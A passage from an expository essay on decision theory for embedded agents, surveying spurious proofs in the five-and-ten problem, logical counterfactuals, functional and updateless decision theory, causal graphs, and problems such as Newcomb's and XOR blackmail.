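4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning from the code of the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
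6. The agent finds the proof and returns 5.

The proof is valid and P is true, but *Embedded Agency* calls the proof spurious because P gives no information about what the $10 bill is worth. More experience would not correct the mistake, since an agent that never takes the $10 bill never gets evidence against P.

The agent could also have proved that taking the $10 bill leads to $10, but it missed this because it acts on the first suitable proof. Slepnev's agent from 2010 finishes its search and uses the highest payoff it has found, so a false premise can only make an option look better, and the agent would then take it. But that design needs a limit on proof length. Slepnev (2011) objects in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* that the limit is an arbitrary constant that nobody can work out from the world program. Without a limit, the agent has to stop at some proof, and it may find what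 he calls a "silly" counterfactual before the "serious" one.

One suggestion under that post is to call an implication silly if the agent could disprove its first part, or prove its second part, with a shorter proof than the whole implication needs. Slepnev answers that someone could alter the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, and the problem with Löb's theorem would return.

The length of a proof can mislead the agent even if nobody interferes. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) considers an agent that checks proofs supplied by another program. The agent rejects invalid proofs, but the supplier can still make it take $5 instead of $10 by giving it a valid spurious one. Slepnev then adds a long calculation to the branch of the world program that returns 10. A proof that isn't spurious has to work through the calculation and the spurious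 proof doesn't, so the spurious proof can easily be shorter. If that branch returned 0 instead, the agent might choose the right action for the same bad reason, so good test results wouldn't show that it evaluates its alternatives properly.

Logicians also study rules of inference for counterfactual assumptions. *On the Proof-Theoretic Structure of Counterfactual Inference* (Więckowski 2025) explains the meaning of counterfactuals through such rules, without possible worlds. This is a general theory of inference, not a theory of agents that reason about their own outputs, so finding out whether such rules can block the spurious proof would take further work.

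### Taking any action the agent can prove it will not take

In 2011 Nesov found a fix that people on the forum call "playing chicken with the universe". Before the agent compares payoffs, it checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action. If it can, it immediately takes that action. Slepnev's version uses a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given statement has a proof, so the proof search needs no length limit.

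1. If the system proves that `agent()` is not a, for some action a, return a.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff that the system proves would follow from it.
3. Return the action with the highest payoff.

If the system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, the agent never acts on the first step, because any proof that triggered it would be a proof of something false. The rule still affects what the system can prove. In the five-and-ten problem, the system can prove from the code of the universe that returning 10 leads to $10. If it could also prove P, it would prove that returning 10 leads to both $10 and $0, and therefore that the agent does not return 10. The agent would then take an action that it had proved it would not take. The truth of P therefore no longer follows from supposing that P is provable, and the argument from Löb's theorem fails at its fourth step.

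Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, examines when an agent needs this protection. For each action, his agents check possible payoffs in a fixed order and keep the first one they can prove. The spurious argument works only if the agent knows this order. Otherwise, the agent cannot infer from "there is a proof that the $10 bill leads to $0" that "I will find that proof before the one for $10". He also determines what a simple agent chooses when it does know its order.

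| Payoff checked first | Bill the agent takes |
|---|---|
| $5 for the $5 bill, $0 for the $10 bill | $5 |
| $0 for both bills | Whichever bill it favours in a tie |
| $10 for both bills | $10 |

Benson-Tilsen proves that agents of this kind can guarantee the best result, whatever the actions turn out to be worth, only by starting their search with the highest possible payoff for every action. This has the same effect as playing chicken, because any action the agent could prove it won't take would look like the best one available.

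The algorithm of Soares and Fallenstein goes through the outcomes from best to worst and returns the first action that provably leads to the outcome it is checking. In a prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The algorithm finds no proof that either action leads to 3, since the copies always act alike. It then proves that cooperating leads to 2, so it cooperates.

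The algorithm can give the wrong answer about agents other than itself. Suppose a program's options are High, Med and Low, with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, but its code always returns Low. Since the program provably doesn't return Med, "Med leads to 3" is vacuously true. If someone uses the algorithm to find the program's best option, and the algorithm checks Med before High, it picks Med. The program ignores this recommendation, so the recommendation cannot make that statement false.

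The repair also applies only where the agent can prove what each action leads to. Slepnev's version fails if any action has no provable payoff. The researchers in the discussion say they have a good account of problems with easy proofs, such as Newcomb's problem and the symmetric prisoner's dilemma, but not of games between agents with different payoffs or different code. Chance events cause a similar difficulty, because an action then has no single outcome to prove. Soares and Fallenstein present their algorithm as a definition of the best action, not a practical method, because it needs a halting oracle, which no computer can contain.

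Another reason Benson-Tilsen finds the repair unappealing is that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. He adds that an agent with access to its own code might delete the rule. But the sabotage is useful because the system, which cannot refute any of the available actions, can assume any one of them without reaching a contradiction, even though the program really returns only one.

### Probabilities for mathematical claims

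Dai's mathematical intuition module assigns probabilities where a proof-based agent would look for proofs. A natural way to fill in the module is to give probabilities to mathematical statements that the agent has not settled, including statements about its own output, and to condition on each possible output in turn. This fails if the agent already knows what it will do. If A is an act that it certainly won't take, then

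```
P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A) = 0 / 0
```

which is undefined for every outcome B.

The agent could avoid conditioning on an event of probability zero by giving itself a small chance of taking each available action. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) object in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that the agent may then judge an action by the unusual circumstances in which it would take it. In their example, an agent is almost certain to take a poor action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays strike its hardware. Suppose, for illustration, that it will take a $10 bill instead of a $5 bill only if struck, and that repairing the damage would cost $20. Conditional on taking the $10 bill, it expects to lose $10, so it takes the $5 bill, even though taking the $10 bill would not damage its hardware.

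In problems with a predictor, the result also depends on whether the randomness changes the forecast and the act together. A commenter on Slepnev's 2011 post suggests imagining that every agent has a small chance of being replaced by one that acts at random. Slepnev grants that this would solve Newcomb's problem if the forecast and the act always changed together, but he finds that assumption too strong. Suppose the agent expects to two-box, but each call to its code has a 1% chance of returning "one box" instead. If the forecast and the act change independently, one-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 and two-boxing is worth $11,000. If a single chance event changes both, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. Whoever sets up the randomness must therefore already know that the forecast depends on the agent's output, which is what the agent was supposed to work out.

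Training the module to be accurate isn't enough, because it has to give sensible answers about the option that the agent rejects, and the facts about what happened do not test those answers. A commenter under Slepnev's 2010 post gives the example of a world that returns 1,000 if the agent returns 1 and 5 otherwise. Suppose the module gives a probability of 99% both to "returning 1 leads to 1" and to "returning 2 leads to 5". The agent then returns 2 and gets 5. Both statements are true, the first one vacuously, so a test that penalises the module only for giving false statements a high probability would find nothing wrong. Slepnev concluded that the difference between truth and provability may be "the heart of decision theory".

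Playing chicken is less effective here too. Benson-Tilsen notes that in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, a rule of taking any action whose probability is zero might only give that action an infinitesimal probability, above zero but smaller than any ordinary fraction. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, proposes treating conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by the ratio above. The agent could then have a definite expectation about taking the $10 bill even if it were certain to take the $5. He claims this can solve the five-and-ten problem. The proposal removes the division by zero, but someone still has to explain which conditional probabilities are reasonable when the condition is impossible.

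The answer may differ between reasoners. Martín Soto's four-post sequence *Counterfactuals and Updatelessness*, which began with *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), concerns what happens when decision theory and game theory are combined with realistic learning. Two of the posts are about disagreements over evidential correlations, meaning how strongly one agent's choice is evidence about another's. Judging by their titles, these posts treat such correlations as subjective and discuss how agents could settle disputes about them. Such a dispute could affect what an updateless agent chooses, since in Newcomb's problem one-boxing is better only if the agent thinks the predictor is accurate enough.

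### Letting the source code depend on the policy

Jessica Taylor thinks the search for a theory of impossible worlds is a mistake. In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, she describes a robot that learns its source code, A, and then takes action X although it felt able to take Y. Later it runs A on the same observations and sees that A returns X. To keep believing that it could have taken Y, it seems to need a possible world in which A returns Y, but there is no such world. She proposes two approaches that don't require one.

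The first is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. While the robot was deciding, it didn't know what it would do, so it could use implications such as "if I take Y, I get $10". Once it knows that it took X, every implication about Y is vacuously true. This view fits the proof-based agents well, and Taylor accepts that an agent of this kind probably has to play chicken to avoid spurious proofs. Her main worry is that whether an action was good depends on who is asking. Someone with a faster computer may already know what the robot will do, and so may have no meaningful implications about its other options.

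On Taylor's second proposal, policy-dependent source code, the same code always produces the same policy, so a robot with a different policy would have had different code. If its policy had been to take Y on seeing that its code was A, its code would have been something else, perhaps B, and it would not have seen A. The world in which it takes Y is then consistent. The robot can prove that A returns X without learning anything about the value of Y, so it doesn't need to play chicken. Taylor had recently come to prefer this view, which she thinks goes naturally with updateless decision theory because both evaluate whole policies.

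The alternatives then have different pasts. Taylor accepts that if the code were B, the programmers would have written B, and something earlier would have led them to do so. The difference would ultimately come from different initial conditions, random events or laws.

Demski objects that these worlds may differ from the real one in ways that shouldn't affect the choice. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between going left for $10 and going right for $5. It has learned to go left, so to evaluate going right it must imagine being a program that goes right despite everything it has learned. The most plausible world containing such a program might be a strange one in which going right pays $100. The agent would then go right in the real world and get $5.

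Demski develops this into a case where the agent can't settle on going left. He considers programs that usually go left but have built-in exceptions. The Nth program goes right if it has made at least N choices and has gone right in no more than 1/N of them. If about a tenth of these programs exist in unusually good worlds, one of the first ten or so probably does. Once the real agent is going left more than about 90% of the time, going right makes it resemble that program, so going right looks attractive again. Demski admits the argument is only rough, since Taylor has not specified a full decision procedure.

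Taylor replies that every approach involves imagining something odd here. If the agent goes right, then either going right maximises its supposed utility function, or it is maximising some other function, or it isn't a maximiser at all. Anyone who keeps the code fixed has to assume the first, which she finds the strangest. She agrees that the issue resembles the smoking lesion, and expects her approach to share much with evidential decision theory, since both treat the kind of agent one is as a consequence of one's policy. This makes her approach less suitable for anyone who adopted updateless decision theory because that theory recommends smoking. Demski finds the proposal more plausible after the exchange but still expects it to fail on his problem.

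The proposal also doesn't determine which code replaces A. One reader suggests using code that is exactly like A except that it returns Y in this one situation. That would keep the alternative world close to the real one, but Taylor warns that a predictor could punish an agent for having special cases in its code.

### Keeping every alternative consistent

Chris Leong also wants each alternative to be a consistent history. In *Decisions: Ontologically Shifting to Determinism*, he accepts that under determinism a different choice requires a different past. Causal theories usually ignore the differences in the past, which he thinks is harmless in most decisions. In Newcomb's problem, however, some of those differences affect the payoff. Leong sees no principled way to include only the ones that do, so for now he would include them all, though he allows that someone may find a better theory.

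Leong describes a decision as if an agent outside all the histories were choosing among them. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, this outside agent prefers the history in which the inside agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000, so the inside agent should take one box. The outside agent is not part of either history, so nobody predicts its choice and the puzzle does not arise again. Leong concedes that this picture still uses the everyday idea of a free chooser, and he doubts that anyone could explain decisions without it.

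Holding the past fixed makes it easy to see that two options are alternatives in the same situation. Leong acknowledges that his approach loses this advantage. If the million is there in one history and missing in the other, the agent seems to face a different problem in each, so we need another reason to think the comparison is fair.

He also leaves open how to construct the histories in general. The description of Newcomb's problem supplies most of what is needed, because it states what the predictor does in response to each choice. The Newcomb program contains less of this information. If S returns "one box", no consistent history contains an agent that runs S on this input and takes both boxes. To construct a two-boxing history, someone has to replace S with other code in both the forecast and the act, and decide how much of the rest of the world to change along with it. Taylor's proposal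 requires the same decision. The proof-based agent avoids it by keeping S and never building the second history, but then its only information about what would follow from two-boxing is a vacuous implication.

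## Can a causal graph show what an updateless decision affects?

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which facts in a situation influence which others. If the graph includes a decision, supposing a different decision means changing whatever lies downstream of it and keeping everything else fixed. Causal decision theorists already use graphs this way. Functional decision theorists want to use them for logical dependence too, where it is harder to say which arrows belong in the graph.

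### Setting a variable by hand

The standard account of these graphs comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each node is a variable, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the first directly influences the second. Each node also has a rule that gives its value, or a probability for each value, from the nodes that point to it. In this graph for Newcomb's problem, "Disposition" is the agent's tendency, at the time of the forecast, to take one box or both:

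```
Disposition ---> Prediction ---> Box ---> Payoff
Disposition ---> Act -------------------> Payoff
```

An intervention sets one variable and cuts the arrows leading into it. The variables downstream then take new values, and the rest keep their old probabilities. This is different from observing the variable. When a barometer's needle drops, rain becomes more likely, because low air pressure both moves the needle and brings rain. If someone pushes the needle down, its position no longer gives any information about the weather.

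Suppose that half of all agents have a one-boxing disposition, that agents always act on their dispositions, and that the predictor is right 99% of the time. Someone who observes an agent taking one box can infer its disposition, and so gives the million a probability of 0.99. Intervening to set "Act" to one-boxing cuts the arrow from "Disposition", so the probability of the million stays at 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5. The expected payoffs are then $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing, which is the comparison a causal decision theorist makes.

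### A node for the decision function

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, keep Pearl's operation but apply it to a different node. In place of "Disposition", their graph has a node F for the output of the agent's decision function:

```
F ---> Prediction ---> Box ---> Payoff
F ---> Act -------------------> Payoff
```

Setting F to "one box" changes the prediction as well as the act, because both are downstream of F. One-boxing is then worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

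The three theories differ only in how they calculate the expected utility of an option a. Let V be the utility of the outcome, x what the agent has observed, and F(x) the output of its decision function on x.

```
Evidential:  E( V | Obs = x, Act = a )
Causal:      E( V | do(Act = a), Obs = x )
Functional:  E( V | do(F(x) = a) )
```

The word "do" marks an intervention, and everything else to the right of the bar is ordinary evidence. The formulas also treat observations differently. A causal agent that observes x revises its probabilities, while a functional agent keeps its probabilities fixed and uses the observation to pick which node to set, F(x) if it observes x and F(y) if it observes y. The theory is updateless because the agent doesn't revise its probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer the agent to choose a whole policy, but this makes no difference in the problems they discuss.

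The functional agent's graph contains a node for the function that uses the graph. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this self-reference is harmless because the agent only needs a name for the function's output, not its value. All three formulas give the same answer when the act correlates only with its effects, as in the coin toss.

The causal and functional formulas give very different results in a problem Gibbard and Harper took from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns Death will come for him tomorrow. Death has predicted perfectly where the man will be and written the city in an appointment book. The man values survival at $1,000,000, and fleeing to Aleppo would cost him $1,000. If he intervenes on F, the city in the book changes along with his own, so he dies either way and saves $1,000 by staying in Damascus.

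Intervening on his act does not change the book. When he is 70% sure that he will stay, he is also 70% sure that the book names Damascus. Fleeing then looks worth 0.7 × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $699,000, and staying only $300,000. Once he decides to flee, staying looks better. The two options look equally good only when he is 50.05% sure of staying, which makes each look worth $499,500. Yudkowsky and Soares offer him, for $1, a coin that even Death cannot predict. Following the coin would give him a real 50% chance of survival, but he turns it down because he already values his options as if he had that chance.

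Schwarz refereed their paper for a journal and published his criticisms as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He replies that most causal decision theorists would not agree that their theory goes wrong in cases like this. He may be right, but a defender of causal decision theory has to explain why the man's choice should not reflect his knowledge that he will die without the coin.

### Who draws the arrows?

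In Newcomb's problem, the functional agent takes one box because the modeler drew an arrow from F, the node for its decision function, to the prediction. In the smoking lesion problem, Yudkowsky and Soares draw no arrow from F to cancer, so their agent smokes. A causal agent can use the same graph for both problems, with the labels changed, because its act causes neither the prediction nor the lesion. A functional agent needs a different graph for each problem, and its choice depends on whether the graph includes the arrow from F.

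Yudkowsky and Soares would ideally do without the graph. They describe an operator, "true", that would take any mathematical statement and return the agent's probabilities if that statement held. For example, it might give the probability of the Riemann hypothesis if the twin prime conjecture were false. They don't know how to define this operator, so they require a graph of the logical dependencies as an input. Pearl explained how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody had done the same for logical structure. Yudkowsky and Soares are unsure whether his framework allows it.

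Another variant avoids the impossible supposition that the agent's own function d gives a different output. The agent imagines using some other function instead, and then imitates the best one. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem forecasts d. To get the right answer, the agent must also imagine every predictor of d behaving as if d were the other function, so it still has to know what depends on d.

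### Does "affects" keep a causal meaning?

If F stood for the state of the agent's brain before the forecast, setting it would be an ordinary causal intervention. A causal theorist would agree that this intervention changes both the prediction and the act. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a causal agent would bind itself to one-boxing if it could do so before the forecast. The causal theorist objects only that an agent already standing in front of the boxes can no longer set its earlier brain state.

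In functional decision theory, the node F has no date, so the agent cannot be too late to set it. A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact that no event causes, so the arrow from F to the prediction does not represent a physical process. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that any signal passes from the agent to the earlier prediction, and they take no position on whether functions exist as objects.

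They use the example of two calculators working out 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other will too, even if humans built one and aliens at the far end of the universe built the other. A common cause in their shared history might explain why two calculators on Earth agree, but these two have no shared history. Agreement alone doesn't justify drawing an arrow in the graph, though. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not change the one in Tokyo.

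The arrows from F have a direction, as causal arrows do. If someone damages the Paris calculator so that it displays 3159, the sum is still 7336 and the Tokyo calculator still displays it. If the sum were 3159, which is impossible, both calculators would display 3159 when working properly. Likewise, someone who grabs the agent's arm and forces it to take both boxes changes the act without changing F or the prediction. So "affects" keeps the part of its causal meaning that specifies what changes when something else does, but it no longer implies an order in time, a physical process, or an intervention that someone could carry out.

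Yudkowsky and Soares use the same comparison against causal decision theory. They argue that imagining a different act while the prediction stays fixed is like imagining a working calculator that displays 3159 when the sum is still 7336. Schwarz answers that causal theorists imagine a possible scenario instead. When they suppose that the agent takes one box, they suppose that its decision process leads to one-boxing this time, and in that scenario the predictor is wrong.

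Schwarz also objects to how functional theorists describe the alternatives. Suppose an ordinary box happens to be empty. Most English speakers would say that the agent would get nothing by taking only that box, even if they knew about the predictor. Functional theorists sometimes say that the agent would find a million. Schwarz recommends that they drop this claim and speak only about what would be true if their theory recommended one-boxing. They would lose little by doing so, because the formula intervenes on F and never on the act. But they then can't defend the formula by appealing to what people ordinarily mean by "if I took one box".

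### Adding the policy to the graph

A later proposal separates two features that functional decision theory combines. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, give each ordinary variable a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how the first one responds to the nodes that point to it. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, or policy. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's mechanism depends on this rule:

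```
Rule ---> Predictor's mechanism ---> Prediction ---> Utility
Rule ---> Decision --------------------------------> Utility
```

Which variables are downstream of an agent's decision rule depends on what it means to intervene on that rule. Suppose two agents with the same source code play a prisoner's dilemma, and each gets its policy by compiling that code. On a physical reading, intervening on one agent's rule changes the compiled result in that agent only. The shared code is then a common cause of both policies, and the other agent's policy stays the same. On a logical reading, the intervention changes how the code compiles everywhere, so the other agent's policy is downstream. The causal graphs for the two readings have the same variables but different arrows.

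MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories in two ways. The first is by how they treat the agent's choice: an evidential theory conditions on it, a causal theory intervenes in a physical graph, and a functional theory intervenes in a logical one. The second is by whether they are updateful or updateless. An updateful theory evaluates decisions after conditioning on what the agent has observed, while an updateless theory evaluates rules without conditioning on observations. An updateless theory needs both changes, because an agent that evaluates rules but still conditions on its observations will nearly always make the same choices as an updateful one.

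The table lists the six combinations and their verdicts. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor fills the second box if it foresees that the agent would take only that box if they saw it full.

| Theory | Expected utility | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful evidential | E(U given Decision, Obs) | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
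| Updateful causal | E(U given do(Decision), Obs), physical graph | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful functional | E(U given do(Decision), Obs), logical graph | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | E(U given Rule) | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | E(U given do(Rule)), physical graph | One box | One box | Defect |
| Updateless functional | E(U given do(Rule)), logical graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

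The third theory needs one more change to the graph. Its agent intervenes on the decision, so the arrow from the rule to the decision has to be reversed.

Standard functional decision theory is in the last row. The verdicts on the transparent boxes follow from being updateless, whichever graph the agent uses. Among the updateless theories, the causal one differs from the other two only in the twin case. Updateless evidential theory gives the same verdicts as functional theory on all three problems, and MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for functional theory. They describe Dai's theory as meant to be evidential, but they would rather classify it as functional because it seems to differ from updateless evidential theory on the smoking lesion.

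The substitute is attractive partly because its probabilities are easier to find. An evidential theorist can watch similar agents face the same problem and record their acts and outcomes. A causal theorist can run a randomised trial, assigning acts to agents in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. The updateless version of the trial assigns decision rules instead of acts. MacDermott and colleagues know of no procedure, even in principle, for finding the probabilities that functional decision theory needs. People can often imagine what would happen if every copy of some code compiled differently, but no experiment can bring that about.

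### Could the agent be the prediction?

An updateless causal agent takes one box only if its rule physically influences the forecast. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) describe a predictor that examines the agent's genes at birth. No later commitment can affect that forecast, so a causal theorist who evaluates commitments from any point after birth still recommends two-boxing. They propose keeping causal decision theory as it is and changing the agent's beliefs about where it is.

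Suppose the predictor forecasts by simulating the agent, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs it $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 in expectation. It remains better as long as the probability of being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001.

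Here, causation runs forward in time as usual, from the simulation to the box. Cooper and colleagues contrast this with functional decision theory, in which a single choice determines both the act and the prediction. In the simulation approach, the agent influences only the prediction if it is the simulation, and only the act if it is the real agent.

Their general model replaces the predictor with any number of "dependants", parts of the world whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy. A policy assigns a probability to each action. A dependence function turns the agent's policy into a policy for each dependant. For example, an exact copy of the agent is a dependant with the same policy as the agent. The world then moves from state to state according to the dependants' actions until it reaches an outcome. The best advance policy is the one with the highest expected utility when the dependence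 function sets each dependant's policy.

In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who makes her choice twice and has forgotten the first time by the second. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only Dorothea defects she gets 5, and if only Theodora defects Dorothea gets 0. When Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

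```
F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³
```

This is what would happen if Theodora simulated Dorothea three times on each occasion and then, with probability 5/6, did what most of the simulations did and, with probability 1/6, did the opposite. There would be six simulations and one real Dorothea. Under Cooper and colleagues' rule, the probability of being in a given position is proportional to the expected number of agents in it, so Dorothea gives herself a 6/7 chance of being a simulation.

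They then ask which policies a causal agent could settle on, meaning policies where no single action looks better to an agent that expects to follow the policy. Dorothea has three such policies. She can cooperate with probability 0.88, which is the best advance policy and gives her about 2.19 on average. She can always defect, for about 2.08. She can also cooperate with probability 0.36, for about 1.68, which is the worst result any policy gives. The worst policy passes because the test considers only small changes in the policy, and these barely affect the average payoff at its lowest point, just as at its highest. So the method makes the best policy acceptable to a causal agent but gives the agent no reason to choose it over the other two.

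The general result is that the best advance policy is always among those a causal agent can settle on, provided that each dependant's policy changes smoothly with the agent's (the dependence function is differentiable) and the dependants randomise independently each time they act. If a dependence function has jumps, then in some problems no reasonable beliefs about location achieve this. Beliefs are "reasonable" here if the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, gives none to situations that cannot arise, and expects a copy to be more likely to take an action if the agent takes that action itself.

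The result covers cases in which no number of simulations would reproduce the dependence. In a second version of the twins' problem, F contains a square root, which simulations cannot produce exactly. Dorothea can still give herself a 5/6 chance of being Theodora, although Theodora simulates nobody. The weight on each dependant reflects how quickly its policy changes as the agent's changes, and infinitely many sets of weights would work. Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies. But someone who wants to know whether she is really in another person's position may not accept that a belief is true because it justifies a good policy.

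The beliefs can also conflict with what the agent sees. Cooper and colleagues mention twins whose shoes are different colours. A twin who sees that her shoes are red would normally conclude that she is not the one with blue shoes. If she does, she no longer thinks her action might be her sister's, and she defects. To reach the best advance policy, she has to give some probability to being her sister despite the shoes. The approach therefore keeps the causal formula by giving up an ordinary inference from observation, which is close to what an updateless agent does.

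### Which computations count as the same?

The dependence function is part of the problem in this model, just as the graph is in functional decision theory. Neither approach explains how to tell whether something in the world depends on the agent's output. A participant in an early forum discussion of Dai's theory raised the same difficulty for world programs. In the Newcomb program, the forecast and the act both call S. Someone could instead write

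```
forecast = S1("newcomb")
act = S("newcomb")
```

where S1 is another name for the same code. Both programs return the same payoff for the output that S actually gives. They differ only about the output it does not give. Someone who changes S and leaves S1 alone will conclude that two-boxing is better. The critic agreed that the first program is the right one but wanted to know why. If the author of a world program must already know which computations change together, the program assumes what the decision theory was supposed to work out.

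Dai replied that a real AI would find out which world programs call it with its present inputs. In a textbook problem, we assume that the predictor has given the agent good evidence about the program. Another participant argued that two programs that disagree about any possible output describe two different problems, so the original description must have left something out. The critic answered that the physical description was complete, and that only the consequences of the other decision were missing, which a decision theory is supposed to supply.

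Nesov's approach partly answers this, because his agent can prove that S and S1 return the same output. But most predictors don't contain the agent's code. As the critic noted, two computations might match only after someone translates the inputs and outputs of one into those of the other. If any translation is allowed, almost everything matches. For example, a light switch that is up computes "one box" for anyone who reads "up" that way. A theory of when two computations are the same therefore needs a rule for which translations count, and a causal graph doesn't supply one.

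The difference between a predictor and a lesion raises the same question. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the predictor's forecast depends on F because the predictor builds an accurate model of the agent and reasons about it, which a lesion does not do. Suppose a predictor fills the boxes by the same rule as before and is 99% accurate, but looks only at one gene. It has no model of the agent's reasoning, so on their account there should be no arrow from F and the agent should take both boxes. Now suppose the predictor also considers the agent's upbringing, then its past choices, and finally its arguments about Newcomb's problem. The arrow has to appear at some point in this sequence, but the theory has no rule for determining where.

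Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a technical difficulty. People can usually tell when someone is predicting them, and the agent needs to answer only a narrow set of questions, such as how a forecast would differ if the agent's function returned something else. An agent could therefore plausibly handle familiar cases. This reasoning is less helpful when people disagree about the familiar case itself, as they do about Newcomb's problem.

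### How far does the supposition reach?

Schwarz has a different worry about the node F. Philosophers understand fairly well what it means to suppose that a particular event at a particular time had gone differently. But the supposition that a function returns "one box" covers everyone who has used that function on that input, at any time or place.

His example is a man deciding whether to have a child. He is sure that having one would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He thinks his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. Suppose he values a happy life at 100, a miserable one at 10 and not existing at 0. Suppose also that his father followed the theory with probability 0.95, and would have had a child if he didn't follow it. If the function returns "no child", the man exists with probability 0.05, for an expected value of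 5. If it returns "child", he exists and is miserable, for a value of 10. Under the theory, he should therefore have the child. A causal agent in his position would take his own existence as settled, choose not to have a child and have a happier life.

A reader objected that the story cannot be true of a whole line of ancestors. If each of them had a child only because their own father had faced the same choice, the first would have had no reason to have a child. The reader added that if the father's choice only makes the son's existence more likely, followers of the theory still do better, because more of them exist. Schwarz replied that he meant the probabilistic version and saw no meaningful statistical sense in which they do better. They disagree about whether to count people who might never have existed, since Schwarz compares only the lives of people who do exist.

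It is also unclear what else changes with F. Suppose the function returns B on one problem and B′ on another, and the agent considers what would happen if it returned A on the first. Schwarz asks whether its output on the second would stay at B′. If it doesn't, the agent might choose an act because of what a different act would achieve in a different problem. Yudkowsky and Soares use a separate node for each input, with no arrows between them, so the second output stays at B′. This keeps the calculation simple, but a real program usually handles many inputs with the same code, and few changes to that code would alter its output on just one.

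Schwarz doubts that the resulting numbers are probabilities. The agent presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic while supposing that its function returns something it does not. But arithmetic implies that the supposition is false, and the ordinary rules of probability require anyone who is certain of a statement to be certain of everything that follows from it. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a result by James Joyce, which derives the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler requirements on preference and belief, applies to their theory. Schwarz replies that Joyce's proof assumes that the agent's probabilities remain coherent under supposition.

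These problems would disappear if the agent supposed only that it is the kind of agent who takes one box, as Schwarz suggests. That is enough for Newcomb's problem, because the predictor examines the agent and would have found a different kind of agent. It is not obviously enough for two copies in distant galaxies, because if one had been a different kind of agent, nothing physical would have made the other different too. To get cooperation, the agent has to suppose that both copies are different, and it then needs a reason to keep them alike in that supposition.

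## Is control of the past anything more than evidence about it?

An agent that wants to cooperate with a distant copy needs a reason to think that the copy's choice would change along with its own. One obvious reason is that its own choice is evidence about the copy's. Critics of the forum post on Ahmed's bet held that Alice determines the result of every computation that refers to her decision procedure. The poster, who had withdrawn the word "change", asked them how this differs from conditioning on the decision, as an evidential theorist does.

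If an agent is certain that taking action a leads to outcome o, then the probability of o given a is 1. Proof-based theories might therefore be an elaborate way of assigning conditional probabilities from the agent's perspective before it observes anything. He reported finding no formally specified problem on which proof-based and evidential agents differ, provided the evidential agent is also updateless or could have committed itself in advance.

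Slepnev answered that proof-based reasoning includes probabilistic reasoning as a special case. Suppose a world is deterministic apart from one coin toss. The agent can treat heads and tails as two deterministic worlds, prove what each policy leads to in both, and rank the pairs of results. In counterfactual mugging, paying leads to the pair (10,000, −100) and refusing leads to (0, 0). The probability of heads, h, affects only the ranking. An agent that scores each pair as h times the first number plus (1 − h) times the second behaves like one that assigns heads probability h.

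This deals with chance events in the world, but it leaves open how to treat a correlation that nobody can derive from the agent's code, such as a statistical link between a gene and a choice. An evidential agent can use such a link, so the two approaches might recommend different choices in these cases.

### A letter about termites

XOR blackmail, a well-known problem for evidential decision theory, does not contain a link of this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the problem to Soares and Fallenstein. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

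A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest, infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. It sends the letter only if either the house has termites or she will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. She knows this rule. Let p be the probability of termites before any letter arrives.

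| Her policy | Termites (probability p) | No termites (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

Suppose that the letter arrives and she reasons evidentially. Given the letter, her paying implies that the house has no termites, so she would lose $1,000. Her refusing implies that it has termites, so she would lose $1,000,000. She therefore pays. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that knowing herself better would not help, because she pays even if she already knows that she is going to.

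Judged in advance, the policies have these expected costs:

```
Pay:     1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)
Refuse:  1,000,000p
```

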